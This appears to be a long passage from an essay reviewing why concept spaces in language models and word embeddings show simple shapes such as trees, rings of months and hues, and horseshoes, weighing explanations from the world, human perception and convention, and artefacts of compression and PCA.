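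Nava and Wyart proved a general version of this result. In any tree that splits in two at every branching point, the main pattern for a broad division is at least as strong as the main pattern for a finer division below it. They assume that co-occurrence is positive, depends only on distance in the tree, and always falls with distance.

Real pairs of words vary around the average, so Nava and Wyart checked whether the predicted patterns still hold despite this variation. They sampled many trees of 15 words from WordNet and compared the predictions with word embeddings and with the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words. Across many subjects, both matched the predictions much better than shuffled words did. They excluded words with more than one meaning in their sample, so the result doesn't cover ambiguous words.

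The same theory reproduces the right angles that Park and colleagues found between the vector for a broad category and the direction from it to a narrower one. Nava and Wyart conclude that the angles need not come from a special mechanism for representing hierarchies. As a check, they gave categories the wrong parents, and the near-right angles disappeared. But this check doesn't address the objection that the angles arise trivially when a category shares words with its parent, because a wrong parent usually shares no words with the category.

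### From patterns to learned categories

Data other than text can also produce a tree. Saxe and colleagues generated artificial items by a process that imitates evolution, in which each property passes down the branches of a tree and has a small chance of changing along each one. Items with a recent common ancestor therefore share more properties. The strongest patterns in the data followed the branches, with broad divisions stronger than fine ones. The researchers also generated data from clusters, rings, grids and orders, all on Kemp and Tenenbaum's list of forms. The rings produced waves, as the months do.

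However, the order in which categories appear depends on the kind of network as well as the data. Saxe and colleagues show that their network learns strong distinctions first only because it has a hidden layer. Without one, it would learn all the distinctions at nearly the same time from the same data.

Some real categories are too weak for the network to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues considered categories hidden among unrelated items and properties, and calculated a measure they call category coherence:

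C = (*p* − *q*)² / (*q*(1 − *q*)) × *kf* / √(*NF*)

Here *k* is the number of items in the category and *f* is the number of properties typical of it. *N* and *F* are the numbers of items and properties in the whole dataset. A member has each typical property with probability *p*, and for every other pairing of an item with a property the probability is *q*. The network learns nothing about the category if C is 1 or less.

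Suppose *p* is 40% and *q* is 10%, so the first factor is 1. A category of 40 items and 40 properties, in a dataset of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, has a coherence of 1,600/1,265, or about 1.26, so the network can learn it. Adding 1,000 unrelated items lowers the coherence to about 0.89, and the network can't learn the category even though its members are as similar as before. Whether a network finds a genuine category can therefore depend on what else is in its training data.

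The same mathematics may apply to language models, which learn by predicting the next word. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, analyse a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. They enter 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training text and 0 if not, then subtract each column's average from its entries. The table isn't square, so they use singular value decomposition, which pairs each pattern across words with a pattern across contexts and gives each pair a strength, called its singular value.

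They tried this on sentences of the form "The organism that lives in water is", followed by the name of an organism. The strongest pattern separated plants from animals. A small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, had learned this distinction after 20 passes through the data. It learned finer distinctions, such as whether an organism lives in water, between passes 40 and 200.

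The results were less tidy for real text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis analysed 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from each of two collections, and found that individual patterns usually had no clear meaning. Combinations of five to seven patterns picked out recognisable groups, including past-tense verbs, numbers and months. So even if the structure comes from statistics, each direction in the space doesn't necessarily stand for a simple concept.

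Their theory also has limits as an account of large models. It assumes that representations have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, whereas practical models have far fewer. It also assumes that each context's representation can take any value. The proof that strong patterns come first uses squared error rather than the loss that language models usually minimise.

There is some evidence that ordinary language contains enough structure for this kind of learning. Huebner and Willits trained three types of network on child-directed speech, which was much noisier than the artificial data in earlier studies, and all three still learned complex relationships of meaning among 720 words.

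### Where the regularities come from

The structure could come from the statistics of the text and still reflect the world. Seasons affect what people do, and people write about what they do, so "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August". The explanation for the surviving circle also depends on one variable, the time of year, affecting many words at once, as we would expect if real seasons had influenced the text. The world could shape the text, which could then shape the model, so both views could be right about different steps.

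These results show that a model can learn the circle from text alone, so the circle is not evidence that the model has any other access to the seasons. It also isn't evidence that the seasons exist, because novels about an invented calendar would produce a similar circle if their months co-occurred in the same way. The days of the week also form a circle, although the week is a human convention.

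The clearest evidence for the statistical view comes from cases where patterns in the text don't match the world. The curve for years has kinks at the world wars because people wrote so much about them, even though time passed at its usual rate. The month of May is shifted from its place on the circle of months because "may" is also a verb.

Text can also be accurate about only part of the world. In New Zealand people ski in August, so a model trained mostly on writing from the northern hemisphere would learn to associate "ski" with "December", which is wrong there. The circle of months would be the same for both hemispheres, but the words for weather and sport would be six months out of place for the southern one.

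The statistical view is weaker as a complete explanation because it doesn't explain the regularities in the data. The mathematics in Karkada and colleagues' work explains why months with a certain pattern of co-occurrence form a circle, but not why English has that pattern. The result for trees has the same gap. Because people compiled WordNet, the match that Nava and Wyart found shows that the way people use words agrees with how lexicographers classify them. Both could reflect real divisions among living things or the way people divide things up.

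## The view that the structure comes from human perception and convention

On this view, the simple shapes in concept spaces come largely from human perception and custom, and models pick them up from what people write and record. People choose what to write about or photograph, and they describe it in languages that already divide things up in particular ways.

Engels and colleagues found that the months and the days of the week form rings in language models. Hues also form a ring in these models, but the reasons for the circular shape differ among the three.

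| Ring | Why the last item is next to the first |
| --- | --- |
| Months | The Earth returns to the same point in its orbit after a year |
| Weekdays | People start counting again after seven days |
| Hues | The two ends of the spectrum look alike to human eyes |

The derivation by Karkada and colleagues explains the resemblance, because an orbit, a custom or the human eye could each cause two words to appear together at a rate that depends on the interval between them. The shape of a ring therefore doesn't reveal its source, and to find the source we have to ask what would change the ring.

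The seven-day week is a custom, since no cycle in the sky lasts exactly seven days. Revolutionary France adopted a ten-day week in 1793, and if it had lasted and spread, models would presumably learn a ring of ten days. The months also depend partly on custom, because nothing in the Earth's orbit divides it into twelve. The Islamic calendar has twelve months too, but its year is about 11 days shorter than the solar year, so its months drift through the seasons and would form a ring with no fixed connection to the weather.

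### What the weekday ring contains

Time passes continuously from Monday to Tuesday, so a ring that represented time would have meaningful positions between the two days. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) looked for such positions, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the model's early representation of a weekday around the ring in equal steps. The model's predictions hardly changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly between them.

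They also gave the model sentences that combined a day with one of 22 clock times. The time shifted the day's position by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving a day along the ring barely changed when the model expected a train to leave, but a change in a direction outside the ring shifted the expected departure by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day, but not as positions between the weekdays on the ring.

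These results suggest that the ring represents seven names in order, as we would expect if it came from convention. But the names of months are also separate words, so the month ring might behave the same way despite its connection to the Earth's orbit.

How a model uses a circle doesn't show where the circle came from either. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by ordinary base-ten addition, and converts the sum back into a position on the circle only in its late layers. It does the same for weekdays and hours. The circle therefore represents the question and the answer, while the calculation in between relies on counting in tens, which is another human convention.

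### The colour circle

The wavelengths of visible light run along a line from violet, at about 400 nanometres, to red, at about 700. In *Dimensions of Color Vision* (1954), the Swedish psychologist Gösta Ekman asked people how similar 14 single-wavelength colours looked. On a scale from 0 to 1, a violet of 434 nanometres had a similarity of 0.02 to a yellow of 584, but 0.16 to a red of 674, although the red is further away in wavelength. Kemp's algorithm arranged these judgements in a ring.

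The ring of hues exists because most people have three types of cone, the cells in the eye that respond to colour. For light of a fixed brightness, two numbers describe the balance among the three types' responses, so colours lie on a plane. Lights of a single wavelength trace an open curve on this plane. Mixtures of light from the two ends of the curve fill the gap with purples, which no single wavelength produces. For a person with only two working types of cone, the same light gives only one number, so hues lie on a line and can't form a ring.

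Text-only models learn some of this structure without seeing any colours. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) compared their representations of colour words with the perceptual colour space CIELAB and found a partial match. Larger models matched CIELAB better, and simple models based on pointwise mutual information (PMI) captured part of its structure. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) found that OpenAI's text embeddings arrange colour names in a loop from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. Purple lies between blue and red on this loop, as it does in human colour perception, although no single wavelength of light looks purple.

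In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked three GPT models to rate the similarity of Ekman's colours. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 and produced the colour circle, and the other two models' correlations were above 0.6. However, each prompt included three human ratings and described colours by codes that list their amounts of red, green and blue light. A model could rate two colours as similar because their codes share a large amount of red, without having learned anything about how they look.

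The same study found a comparable pattern in pitch. Frequency runs along a line, but Western listeners hear notes an octave apart as especially similar. The models' similarity ratings also peaked at the octave, which bends the line into a spiral. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so the spiral reflects both a physical ratio and how people hear it.

Other evidence suggests that the match with human colour vision is limited. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) gave models people's descriptions of colours and compared the models' similarities with CIELAB, using a measure that is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for no match. On samples of 122 English descriptions, the scores of five text-only models peaked at 0.20 to 0.26, mostly in the earliest layers, and fell to 0.08 to 0.17 by the last layer.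 Descriptions containing a basic colour word, such as "bright red", reached 0.31 to 0.41, while those without one, such as "dull teal", reached at most 0.10. These figures are compatible with the loop that Modell and colleagues found, because that study kept only strong colours with obvious names.

Descriptions in different languages matched each other much better than they matched CIELAB, scoring 0.60 to 0.71 against each other in the models' input embeddings. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a shared geometry of colour language rather than of colour perception. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because each comparison between languages was made within a single model, where the languages can share pieces of words. The models also encode more about hue than their overall match with CIELAB suggests. In one model, a linear probe separated warm colours from cool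 ones with 96.7% accuracy.

Languages also divide the same colours differently. Russian has separate basic words for darker and lighter blue, *siniy* and *goluboy*. Marjieh and colleagues asked people and GPT-4 to name 330 colours in Russian. Among people, *siniy* was the most common answer for 29 colours and *goluboy* for 26. For GPT-4, the counts were 18 and 33. GPT-4 received the same colour codes in English and Russian, so the difference between its English and Russian categories came from the language.

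### Whether evaluation, potency and activity describe things

Osgood's three rating dimensions may also partly reflect the people doing the rating. The scales for potency and activity include physical ones such as heavy–light and fast–slow, but Osgood's students used them to rate "sin" as well as "boulder". Sin has no weight, so people who call it heavy are describing how it affects them. Osgood later suggested that the dimensions correspond to what matters most when we meet something unfamiliar: whether it is good or bad for us, whether it is stronger than we are, and whether it is active. These depend on both the thing and the person.

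In *Cross-Cultural Universals of Affective Meaning* (1975), Osgood, William May and Murray Miron looked for the three dimensions among teenage boys in more than 20 language communities. The boys supplied adjectives for 100 nouns, and the researchers built each language's scales from its own adjectives. All three dimensions appeared when the researchers analysed the communities together. Evaluation was the most consistent, while potency and activity were less clear in some places. The nouns had to translate easily, which probably favoured agreement between languages.

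In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019), Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues studied words that name more than one emotion in 2,474 languages. They treated two emotions as close in meaning if languages often use one word for both. The main distinctions in every language family were pleasantness and bodily arousal, which resemble evaluation and activity. Other details varied, though families from neighbouring regions were more alike.

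Neither study can show whether the dimensions come from things or from people, because all the speakers have similar bodies and live in the same physical world. Agreement across cultures is evidence against local convention as the source, but shared human perception could still explain it.

### Reading properties from word embeddings

We can compare people's judgments of properties such as size and danger with measurements. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, tested whether word embeddings contain such properties. They built scales for 17 properties from pairs of opposite words, such as "small" and "large". They scored the members of suitable categories on these scales and compared the scores with ratings from 25 people for each combination of category and property.

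Across 52 category-property pairs, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.47. The method recovered ratings of size for animals and mythological creatures, but results varied widely for other properties.

| Category | Property | Correlation with ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First names | Gender | 0.94 |
| Weather | Danger | 0.79 |
| Mythological creatures | Danger | 0.72 |
| World cities | Danger | 0.71 |
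| First names | Intelligence | 0.65 |
| Animals | Danger | 0.60 |
| Animals | Intelligence | 0.08 |
| US states | Cost | 0.02 |
| World cities | Cost | −0.16 |

Grand and colleagues compared the embedding scores only with people's ratings, not with measurements, but the pattern suggests that embeddings reflect what people believe and talk about. The scores matched danger ratings better for mythological creatures, which don't exist, than for animals. They matched intelligence ratings for first names, though names themselves have no intelligence, but not for animals, which do differ in intelligence. They barely matched people's ratings of cost for cities and states, even though actual costs are recorded.

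Ratings can also be poor evidence about the facts. Grand and colleagues had to drop their test of cities by temperature because the raters barely agreed, even though weather stations record those temperatures every day. Even when raters agree, they can be wrong. Most people would probably rate a shark as more dangerous than a mosquito, but mosquitoes kill far more people by spreading disease. An embedding that matched such ratings perfectly would reproduce the mistake.

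### How far people share a structure

If concept spaces come from human minds, it matters whether those minds have the same structure. The ratings that Grand and colleagues collected suggest that people largely agree when given a scale. When the researchers split the 25 raters into two halves, the halves' average ratings typically correlated at 0.94. But averaging hides individual differences, and two halves of that size would agree this closely even if individual raters correlated with one another at only about 0.56.

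People differ more when they choose their own criteria. In *Finding motifs in mental representations of faces, places, and objects*, Colón and Rogers (2025) showed people one picture and asked which of two others was more like it. The 32 pictures in each category varied in five ways. The faces, for instance, differed in age, race, gender, location and time of day. Colón and Rogers used each person's choices, about 600 in all, to build a five-dimensional space for that person, then grouped people whose spaces had similar shapes.

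The 41 people who judged faces fell into three groups. In one group's space, a simple classifier could recover a face's race, gender and age almost perfectly, but its location and time of day only slightly better than chance. In another group's space, the classifier recovered location 91% of the time and time of day 82% of the time, but did no better than about chance on age and gender. A single average space for everyone would have hidden this difference.

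The result is less clear for the other pictures. The analysis divided people into two groups for places and two for objects, but both object groups relied mainly on the object's type and size. The procedure for choosing the number of groups can't return just one, so it would have divided people even if they differed only by chance. The faces provide better evidence of real differences between people, because the groups differed greatly in which features they used. Different people may therefore impose different structures on the same things, and a model that learns from many people's writing may learn a mixture that doesn't exactly match any one person's structure.

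### What the world requires of perception and convention

Someone who thinks the structure comes from the world can reply that perception and convention have to work in that world. Eyes evolved because they helped animals find food and avoid danger, and people often abandon customs that stop working. By 1582 the Julian calendar was about ten days out of step with the seasons, so Pope Gregory XIII removed ten days. But people correct a convention to fit the world only as far as their purposes require. The Islamic calendar also drifts through the seasons, which isn't an error because it is meant to follow the Moon.

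Colour vision partly matches the physical structure of light. Lights of neighbouring wavelengths usually look similar, so most of the colour circle follows the order of the spectrum. But a mixture of red and green light can look the same as a pure yellow, and the circle joins the two ends of the spectrum, which are far apart in wavelength. Colour vision can be useful, for example in finding ripe fruit among leaves, without preserving either the physical differences between lights or the overall form of the spectrum.

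Photographs can't easily show that the circle of hues comes from the world. Huh and colleagues derived an arrangement of colours from neighbouring pixels that roughly matched human perception, and *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a ring of hues in models that process images and text. But digital photographs store colour as amounts of red, green and blue light, a format chosen to suit the three types of human cone, so they already reflect human vision before a model processes them.

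The practical success of the seven-day week is even weaker evidence that its structure comes from the world, because a week of almost any length would work if everyone followed it. But once people follow it, it becomes a fact about their society. Schools and offices close on certain days, and traffic and electricity use change with them. A language model that learns the seven-day cycle has learned something true that exists outside the model, although the cycle depends on people.

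## The view that the structure comes from compression and methods of analysis

A sceptic can accept that the world, the data and people all influence concept spaces, but doubt that any of them explains why the spaces look simple. Large tables of data can often be closely approximated by much simpler ones, whatever the data describe. The usual methods of analysis turn very different data into similar curves, and networks use more of their representational space for simple features than for complex ones that matter just as much. If these effects are strong enough, concept spaces would appear to have few dimensions and familiar shapes even if the world were complicated.

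### Why large tables look simple

The rank of a table of ratings or co-occurrences is the smallest number of patterns that add up to the table. A pattern is a table in which each entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. A word embedding with 300 dimensions, for example, approximates a co-occurrence table by a table whose rank is at most 300.

Tables of real data are often close to low-rank ones. Udell and Townsend (2017), in *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?*, explain this by assuming that each row and each column has its own latent variables, and that every entry is a smooth function of the two sets. Analysts usually look for the reason in the subject matter, and may conclude from low-rank film ratings that films belong to a few genres, but this explanation doesn't depend on genres.

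The simplest case has one latent variable for each viewer and one for each film. Call them *x* and *y*, let both lie between −1 and 1, and suppose the rating is e^(*xy*). This function equals an endless sum:

e^(*xy*) = 1 + *xy* + *x*²*y*²/2 + *x*³*y*³/6 + …

Each term is a pattern, because it multiplies a number for the viewer by a number for the film. The sum of the four terms shown is always within 0.052 of the exact value, and the sum of six terms is always within 0.002. So even with a million viewers and a million films, every entry in the table is within 0.052 of the matching entry in a table of rank four.

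The sum needs far more terms when there are many latent variables. With 1,000 variables, there are already about 168 million terms up to the third power. Udell and Townsend therefore add a second step, based on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. By this lemma, a set of points in a space of any dimension can be projected into far fewer dimensions while nearly preserving their dot products. The number of dimensions needed depends on the number of points and the permitted error, but not on the dimension of the original space.

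Together, the two steps give a limit on the rank needed to match every entry of a table with *m* rows and *n* columns. If the permitted error is a fraction ε of the function's largest value, the rank is at most

8 log(*m* + *n* + 1) × (1 + *K*/ε)²

where *K* is a constant that depends on the function and the latent variables. Going from a thousand rows and columns to a million doesn't quite double this limit. Udell and Townsend describe the result as "bad news for those who attempt to find meaning in low rank structure".

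### How much error to allow

Halving a small ε roughly quadruples the limit, and when ε is large, the approximation can leave out most of what is in the data.

Udell and Townsend give a related limit on rank that applies even to a table with 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. Such a table describes unrelated concepts, since each item is similar only to itself. Its exact rank is the number of items. With a permitted error of 0.1, however, the limit is about 104,000 for a million items and about 154,000 for a billion, so a billion unrelated concepts would seem to need only 0.015% as many dimensions as concepts.

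The same problem affects their numerical experiment. They placed random points on a sphere in 1,000 dimensions and filled tables of up to 3,000 rows with e^(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance between two points. At strict tolerances, their estimate of the rank grew in proportion to the size of the table, and at loose ones it grew roughly with its logarithm. But random points on such a sphere are nearly all the same distance apart, so almost every entry is close to 0.135. A table with 0.135 in every position has a rank of one, and it would match more than 99.9% of the entries to within their loosest tolerance, 0.03.

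Budzinskiy (2024), in *When big data actually are low-rank*, found a more basic problem with Udell and Townsend's claim that the number of latent variables doesn't matter. The constants in their proof contain that number raised to its own power, which is ten billion for ten variables. Budzinskiy proved the claim for some narrower kinds of function, including those that depend only on the dot product of the two sets of variables or only on the distance between them. Similarities in a concept space are often functions of this kind.

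Even then, the guaranteed ranks are large. For dot products between points within one unit of the origin, with a permitted error of 0.1, Budzinskiy's limit is 21,713 dimensions for 100,000 items and 38,291 for a billion. Below 18,964 items, it guarantees no reduction. For a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the size Karkada and colleagues used, the same formula gives about 19,200 dimensions. Lowering that to 300 would require a permitted error of 0.8, even though the largest possible dot product is 1.

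These theorems therefore can't explain why three factors summarise Osgood's ratings or why a few hundred dimensions are enough for useful word embeddings. They give only upper limits on the rank. If the actual rank is much lower, the reason must be something more specific about the data.

Smoothness is itself a regularity. Udell and Townsend point out that a table of random numbers almost always has full rank, so real datasets must be far from random. Film ratings fit their assumption only if similar viewers give similar films similar ratings, which is a fact about viewers and films. The theorem does undermine the inference from few dimensions to few causes, because many smooth influences can produce a table that looks as simple as one produced by a few.

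### Horseshoes in voting records

Methods that turn tables into pictures can add shapes of their own. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) studied one such shape using votes in the US House of Representatives in 2005. For the 401 members who had voted in at least 90% of 669 roll calls, they measured the distance between each pair by how often the two voted differently.

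A disagreement rate is most informative for members who vote alike, so they then replaced each distance *d* with 1 − e^(−*d*), which shrinks large distances more than small ones. Next they used multidimensional scaling, which places items in a few dimensions so that the distances between them match a given table as closely as possible. In three dimensions, the members formed two separate horseshoes, one for each party.

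To explain the shape, Diaconis and colleagues analysed an imaginary legislature whose members stand at equal intervals on a line from left to right. Each bill divides the line at a random point, and members on one side vote yes while those on the other vote no. The share of bills on which two members disagree is therefore proportional to the distance between them. For a member at position *x*, where *x* runs from 0 to 1, scaling gives two coordinates, approximately 0.26 sin(3.67(*x* − ½)) and 0.14 cos(6.39(*x* − ½)).

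| Position on the line | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (far left) | −0.26 | −0.14 |
| 0.25 | −0.21 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 (centre) | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| 1 (far right) | 0.26 | −0.14 |

The line has turned into an arch. On the line, the two extremes are twice as far from each other as from the centre, but on the arch they are only about 1.3 times as far. The bend doesn't correspond to how anyone in this legislature votes. Scaling would have recovered the straight line if the distances had been exact.

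For two parties that have nothing in common, the theory predicts one strong component that separates the parties and two weaker components of equal strength that order the members within each party. In the real data, the strengths were 0.132, 0.0076 and 0.0063, which fits the prediction well.

Horseshoes are common in other fields too. Ecologists who recorded conditions in ten-kilometre squares of Belgium found one that mostly followed altitude, and a count of species around Boomer Lake gave one that followed distance from the water. Archaeologists find them when they order objects by age. The same curve can therefore come from altitude, age or politics, and researchers can tell which only by using outside information.

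Diaconis and colleagues looked for such information in ratings by Americans for Democratic Action and the *National Journal* of how liberally members voted. The ratings mostly agreed with the order along the horseshoes, but not for some Republicans. Mary Bono of California and Gil Gutknecht of Minnesota each took the liberal side on 3 of the 20 votes that Americans for Democratic Action counted, but never on the same vote. Scaling ranked them 248th and 373rd. The order along the curve reflects who votes with whom, which is related to political ideology but not the same thing.

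### Waves from data that don't oscillate

The sine and cosine in the imaginary legislature arise for the same reason as the waves that Karkada and colleagues derived for months and years. Suppose items stand at equal intervals around a ring, and two items *d* places apart have a similarity of *c*(*d*). Give each item *j* the value cos(*ωj*), a wave that completes a whole number of cycles around the ring. Multiplying the table of similarities by this wave combines the values of each item's neighbours, and the two neighbours *d* places away from item *j* contribute

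*c*(*d*) cos(*ω*(*j* + *d*)) + *c*(*d*) cos(*ω*(*j* − *d*)) = 2*c*(*d*) cos(*ωd*) × cos(*ωj*)

The part before the multiplication sign is the same for every item. Adding up the terms for all separations therefore gives the original wave multiplied by a single number, so the wave is a component of the table. This holds for any *c*, which only determines how strong each wave is. If similarity falls smoothly with separation, the slowest waves are usually the strongest. When the items lie on a line, as the years do, the ends disturb this pattern slightly.

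Principal component analysis can produce smooth waves from random numbers. In a 2012 blog post, Konstantin generated 50 random values and repeated each one five times to make a jagged list of 250 numbers. He made 1,000 copies, shifted each by a random amount, and ran the analysis on them. The components were smooth sine and cosine waves, although no copy contained such a wave. The waves came from the random shifts, which made every position equivalent, so the relation between two positions depended only on their separation.

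*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) warns neuroscientists about this effect. A commentary on the paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), explains that recordings of brain activity and behaviour usually change smoothly, and that the same event may come earlier in one recording than in another. Either property can produce oscillating components even when nothing in the brain oscillates. Similarly, photographs have wave-like components because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the same connection for physical systems on a regular grid when the same rules apply at every point.

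Smoothness can also arise from the accumulation of random changes. The blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* describes how the principal components of a neural network's weights, saved at intervals during training, traced unexpected loops. The post finds the explanation in a 2018 paper by Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein about random walks, in which every step goes in a random direction. Successive positions are close together only because each step starts where the last one ended.

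For a long random walk in a very large number of dimensions, the *k*th component is a wave that accounts for 6/(π²*k*²) of the variance. The first three components therefore account for 61%, 15% and 7%. The participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension, is exactly 2.5, even though the walk has no preferred direction among its thousands of dimensions. An analyst who plotted the first three components would see a smooth curve that accounts for 83% of the variance.

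When concepts lie along a smooth curve, we can infer that they have an order and that their similarity falls with separation in that order, but not that the curve's bends stand for anything. A closed ring is somewhat better evidence than an arch, because the last item has to be similar to the first. December is close to January in word embeddings, whereas the two extremes in the imaginary legislature remain the furthest apart.

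More flexible methods don't remove the problem. Dyer and Kording show that a round cloud, several separate clusters and a drawing of a dinosaur can all have the same principal components. Isomap, which measures distance along the data, would reveal that the dinosaur is one continuous line. But jPCA, which is designed to find rotation, has found it in data that had none. In contrastive learning, which Huh and colleagues' derivation relies on, the result depends on which pairs the researchers treat as related.

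### Comparing with data that lack the structure

The standard defence is to run the same method on a null model, artificial data built to lack the structure in question, and examine the result. Course notes from SOCR, a statistics teaching resource at the University of Michigan, list several ways to decide how many components to keep, and two of them use null models.

One is the broken-stick rule, which compares the components' shares of the variance with the lengths of the pieces of a stick broken at random. If a stick breaks into two pieces, the longer one averages 75% of the length. For the five animals rated for size and ferocity, the first component had 78% of the variance, which is barely more than a random division would give.

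The other is parallel analysis, which compares the components of the real table with those of random tables of the same size. Osgood had 50 scales and 2,000 ratings on each. If all the ratings were independent, the largest noise component would account for about 2.6% of the variance, far less than the 7.6% for potency and the 6.2% for activity. But the ratings covered only 20 concepts. If all the students had agreed perfectly, the table would have had only 20 different rows, and the largest noise component would have accounted for about 12%. The students presumably agreed to some extent, so the right figure is between the two. Evaluation, at 33.8%, is above both figures, but potency and activity may be no larger than noise would produce. That fits the poor match Osgood found when he looked for them without the 20 concepts.

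A permutation test shuffles the real values to create null data. *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning*, a study that includes a simulated network of neurons, used 10,000 shuffles to test whether three settings of the network's input varied together more than expected by chance.

But shuffling can make the test too easy to pass. If we shuffle each coordinate of a random walk separately, we break the connection between its successive positions. For a walk of 1,000 steps in 1,000 dimensions, the first component's share of the variance drops from about 61% to roughly 1%. The walk's structure would then appear overwhelmingly significant, although the test detected only that each position is near the one before. A better null model for a curve would keep only its smoothness, for example by using random walks of the same length or random data whose similarities fall at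 the same rate.

The features that remain after such a comparison, like the kinks at the world wars in the curve for years, are more informative about the particular data. Another good check is to change the data while keeping the method fixed. Karkada and colleagues recovered the order of the months from ten seasonal words but not from number words, so the calculation doesn't produce a circle from just any data.

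### Simple features take up more of the space

Even a perfect method of analysis would describe a network that has its own biases. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to compute several features of the same inputs, so they knew exactly what each network had to represent. In their first experiments, an easy feature was linear and a hard one was not. A natural way to compute the hard feature starts by adding four inputs, each 0 or 1.

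After training, the networks computed both features correctly, but their representations were biased towards the easy one. This can happen, for example, when a network represents the easy feature with a larger signal.

Suppose a network represents an easy feature as +2 or −2 in one direction and a hard feature as +0.5 or −0.5 in another. If both values of each feature are equally common, the variances are 4 and 0.25, so the easy feature has 94% of the total. The next layer can multiply the hard feature by four and use both equally well. Variance measures how large a signal is, not how much the network depends on it, so an analyst who kept only the first principal component would miss the hard feature, although the network relies on it just as much.

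Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, looked into the causes. Networks tend to learn simpler features earlier, and features learned earlier take up more of the representation. When they trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap shrank but didn't disappear. Another possible cause is that all the natural ways to represent a linear feature are equivalent up to a linear transformation, but a nonlinear feature can have several natural representations that aren't equivalent in this way. For example, a network could decide whether four inputs contain an odd number of 1s by counting the 1s, or by comparing the inputs in pairs and then comparing the results.

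Lampinen and colleagues also found that representations are biased towards some features over others because of how common the features are in the data or where they come in a sequence, as well as how complex they are. They cite other work that found similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

A distinction can be large in a concept space because it is common in the data or because it is easy for the network to compute. Its size reflects the data in the first case, though not necessarily the world, and mainly reflects the network in the second. Saxe and colleagues' network learned the division between animals and plants first because many properties in the data differ between the two, so the size of that division reflects the data. For most distinctions in a large language model, nobody has separated the two causes.

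### When a simplified model stops matching the original

Researchers often study a simplified version of a network, for example by keeping only its largest components or by replacing similar representations with a single typical one. If the simplified version behaves like the original, they take it as an explanation of how the original works. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the two still match when the inputs change.

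They trained transformers on two kinds of task with known rules. One used Dyck languages, sets of strings with correctly matched brackets, such as "([])". The other was completing computer code. They simplified the trained models by dimension reduction and clustering, then compared each simplified version with its original on data like the training data and on data that required the models to apply the rules in new situations. The simplified versions consistently matched the originals less well on the new kinds of data.

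Suppose that one training string in 1,000 has brackets nested more than ten deep, and that a model marks these strings with a 1 in some direction and all others with a 0. The variance in that direction is only about 0.001, so a method that keeps the largest components will discard it. The simplified model will still match the original on 999 strings out of 1,000, but it could be wrong every time on a test of only deeply nested strings.

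Friedman and colleagues also found the opposite error, in which the simplified version generalised better than the original. This is a particular problem for studies of simple structure, because the analyst would credit the model with a neater rule than the one it follows. Plots of concept spaces carry the same risk. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama's predicted departure time for a train depended on a direction outside the weekday ring, so a plot of the ring leaves out part of what the model represents about time.

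The best way to test these worries is to change a representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If a circle were only a product of principal component analysis, moving a model's activity around it should have no systematic effect on the model's answers. Engels and colleagues found such an effect for weekdays and months in Mistral and Llama, so at least those circles are part of how the models work. Few of the other reported shapes have passed a test like this.

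Interventions also have limits. Lampinen and colleagues noted in 2024 that even if changing a linear feature is enough to alter a model's output, a nonlinear feature could still play a role. The intervention may override a nonlinear feature that normally contributes to the answer. The linear feature would then be a real part of the mechanism, but the model's usual computation would be more complicated than the experiment suggests.

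## Whether independently trained models agree, and on what

If the structure of concept spaces comes from the world, models trained separately should learn similar structures. To test this, researchers give two models the same items and compare how each one arranges them. They can't compare coordinates directly, because two models rarely have the same axes or even the same number of them. Most of the evidence comes from two measures, which in 2026 produced opposite results for the same models.

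### Neighbours and dot products

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of an item's nearest neighbours that two models have in common, averaged over all items. For example, one model might give equal weight to the size and ferocity ratings of the five animals, while another counts size double. The table lists each animal's two nearest neighbours.

| Animal | Equal weights | Size doubled | Neighbours in common |
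| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse | Rabbit, cow | Rabbit, wolf | 1 |
| Rabbit | Mouse, cow | Mouse, wolf | 1 |
| Wolf | Lion, cow | Lion, cow | 2 |
| Lion | Wolf, cow | Wolf, cow | 2 |
| Cow | Rabbit, wolf | Lion, wolf | 1 |

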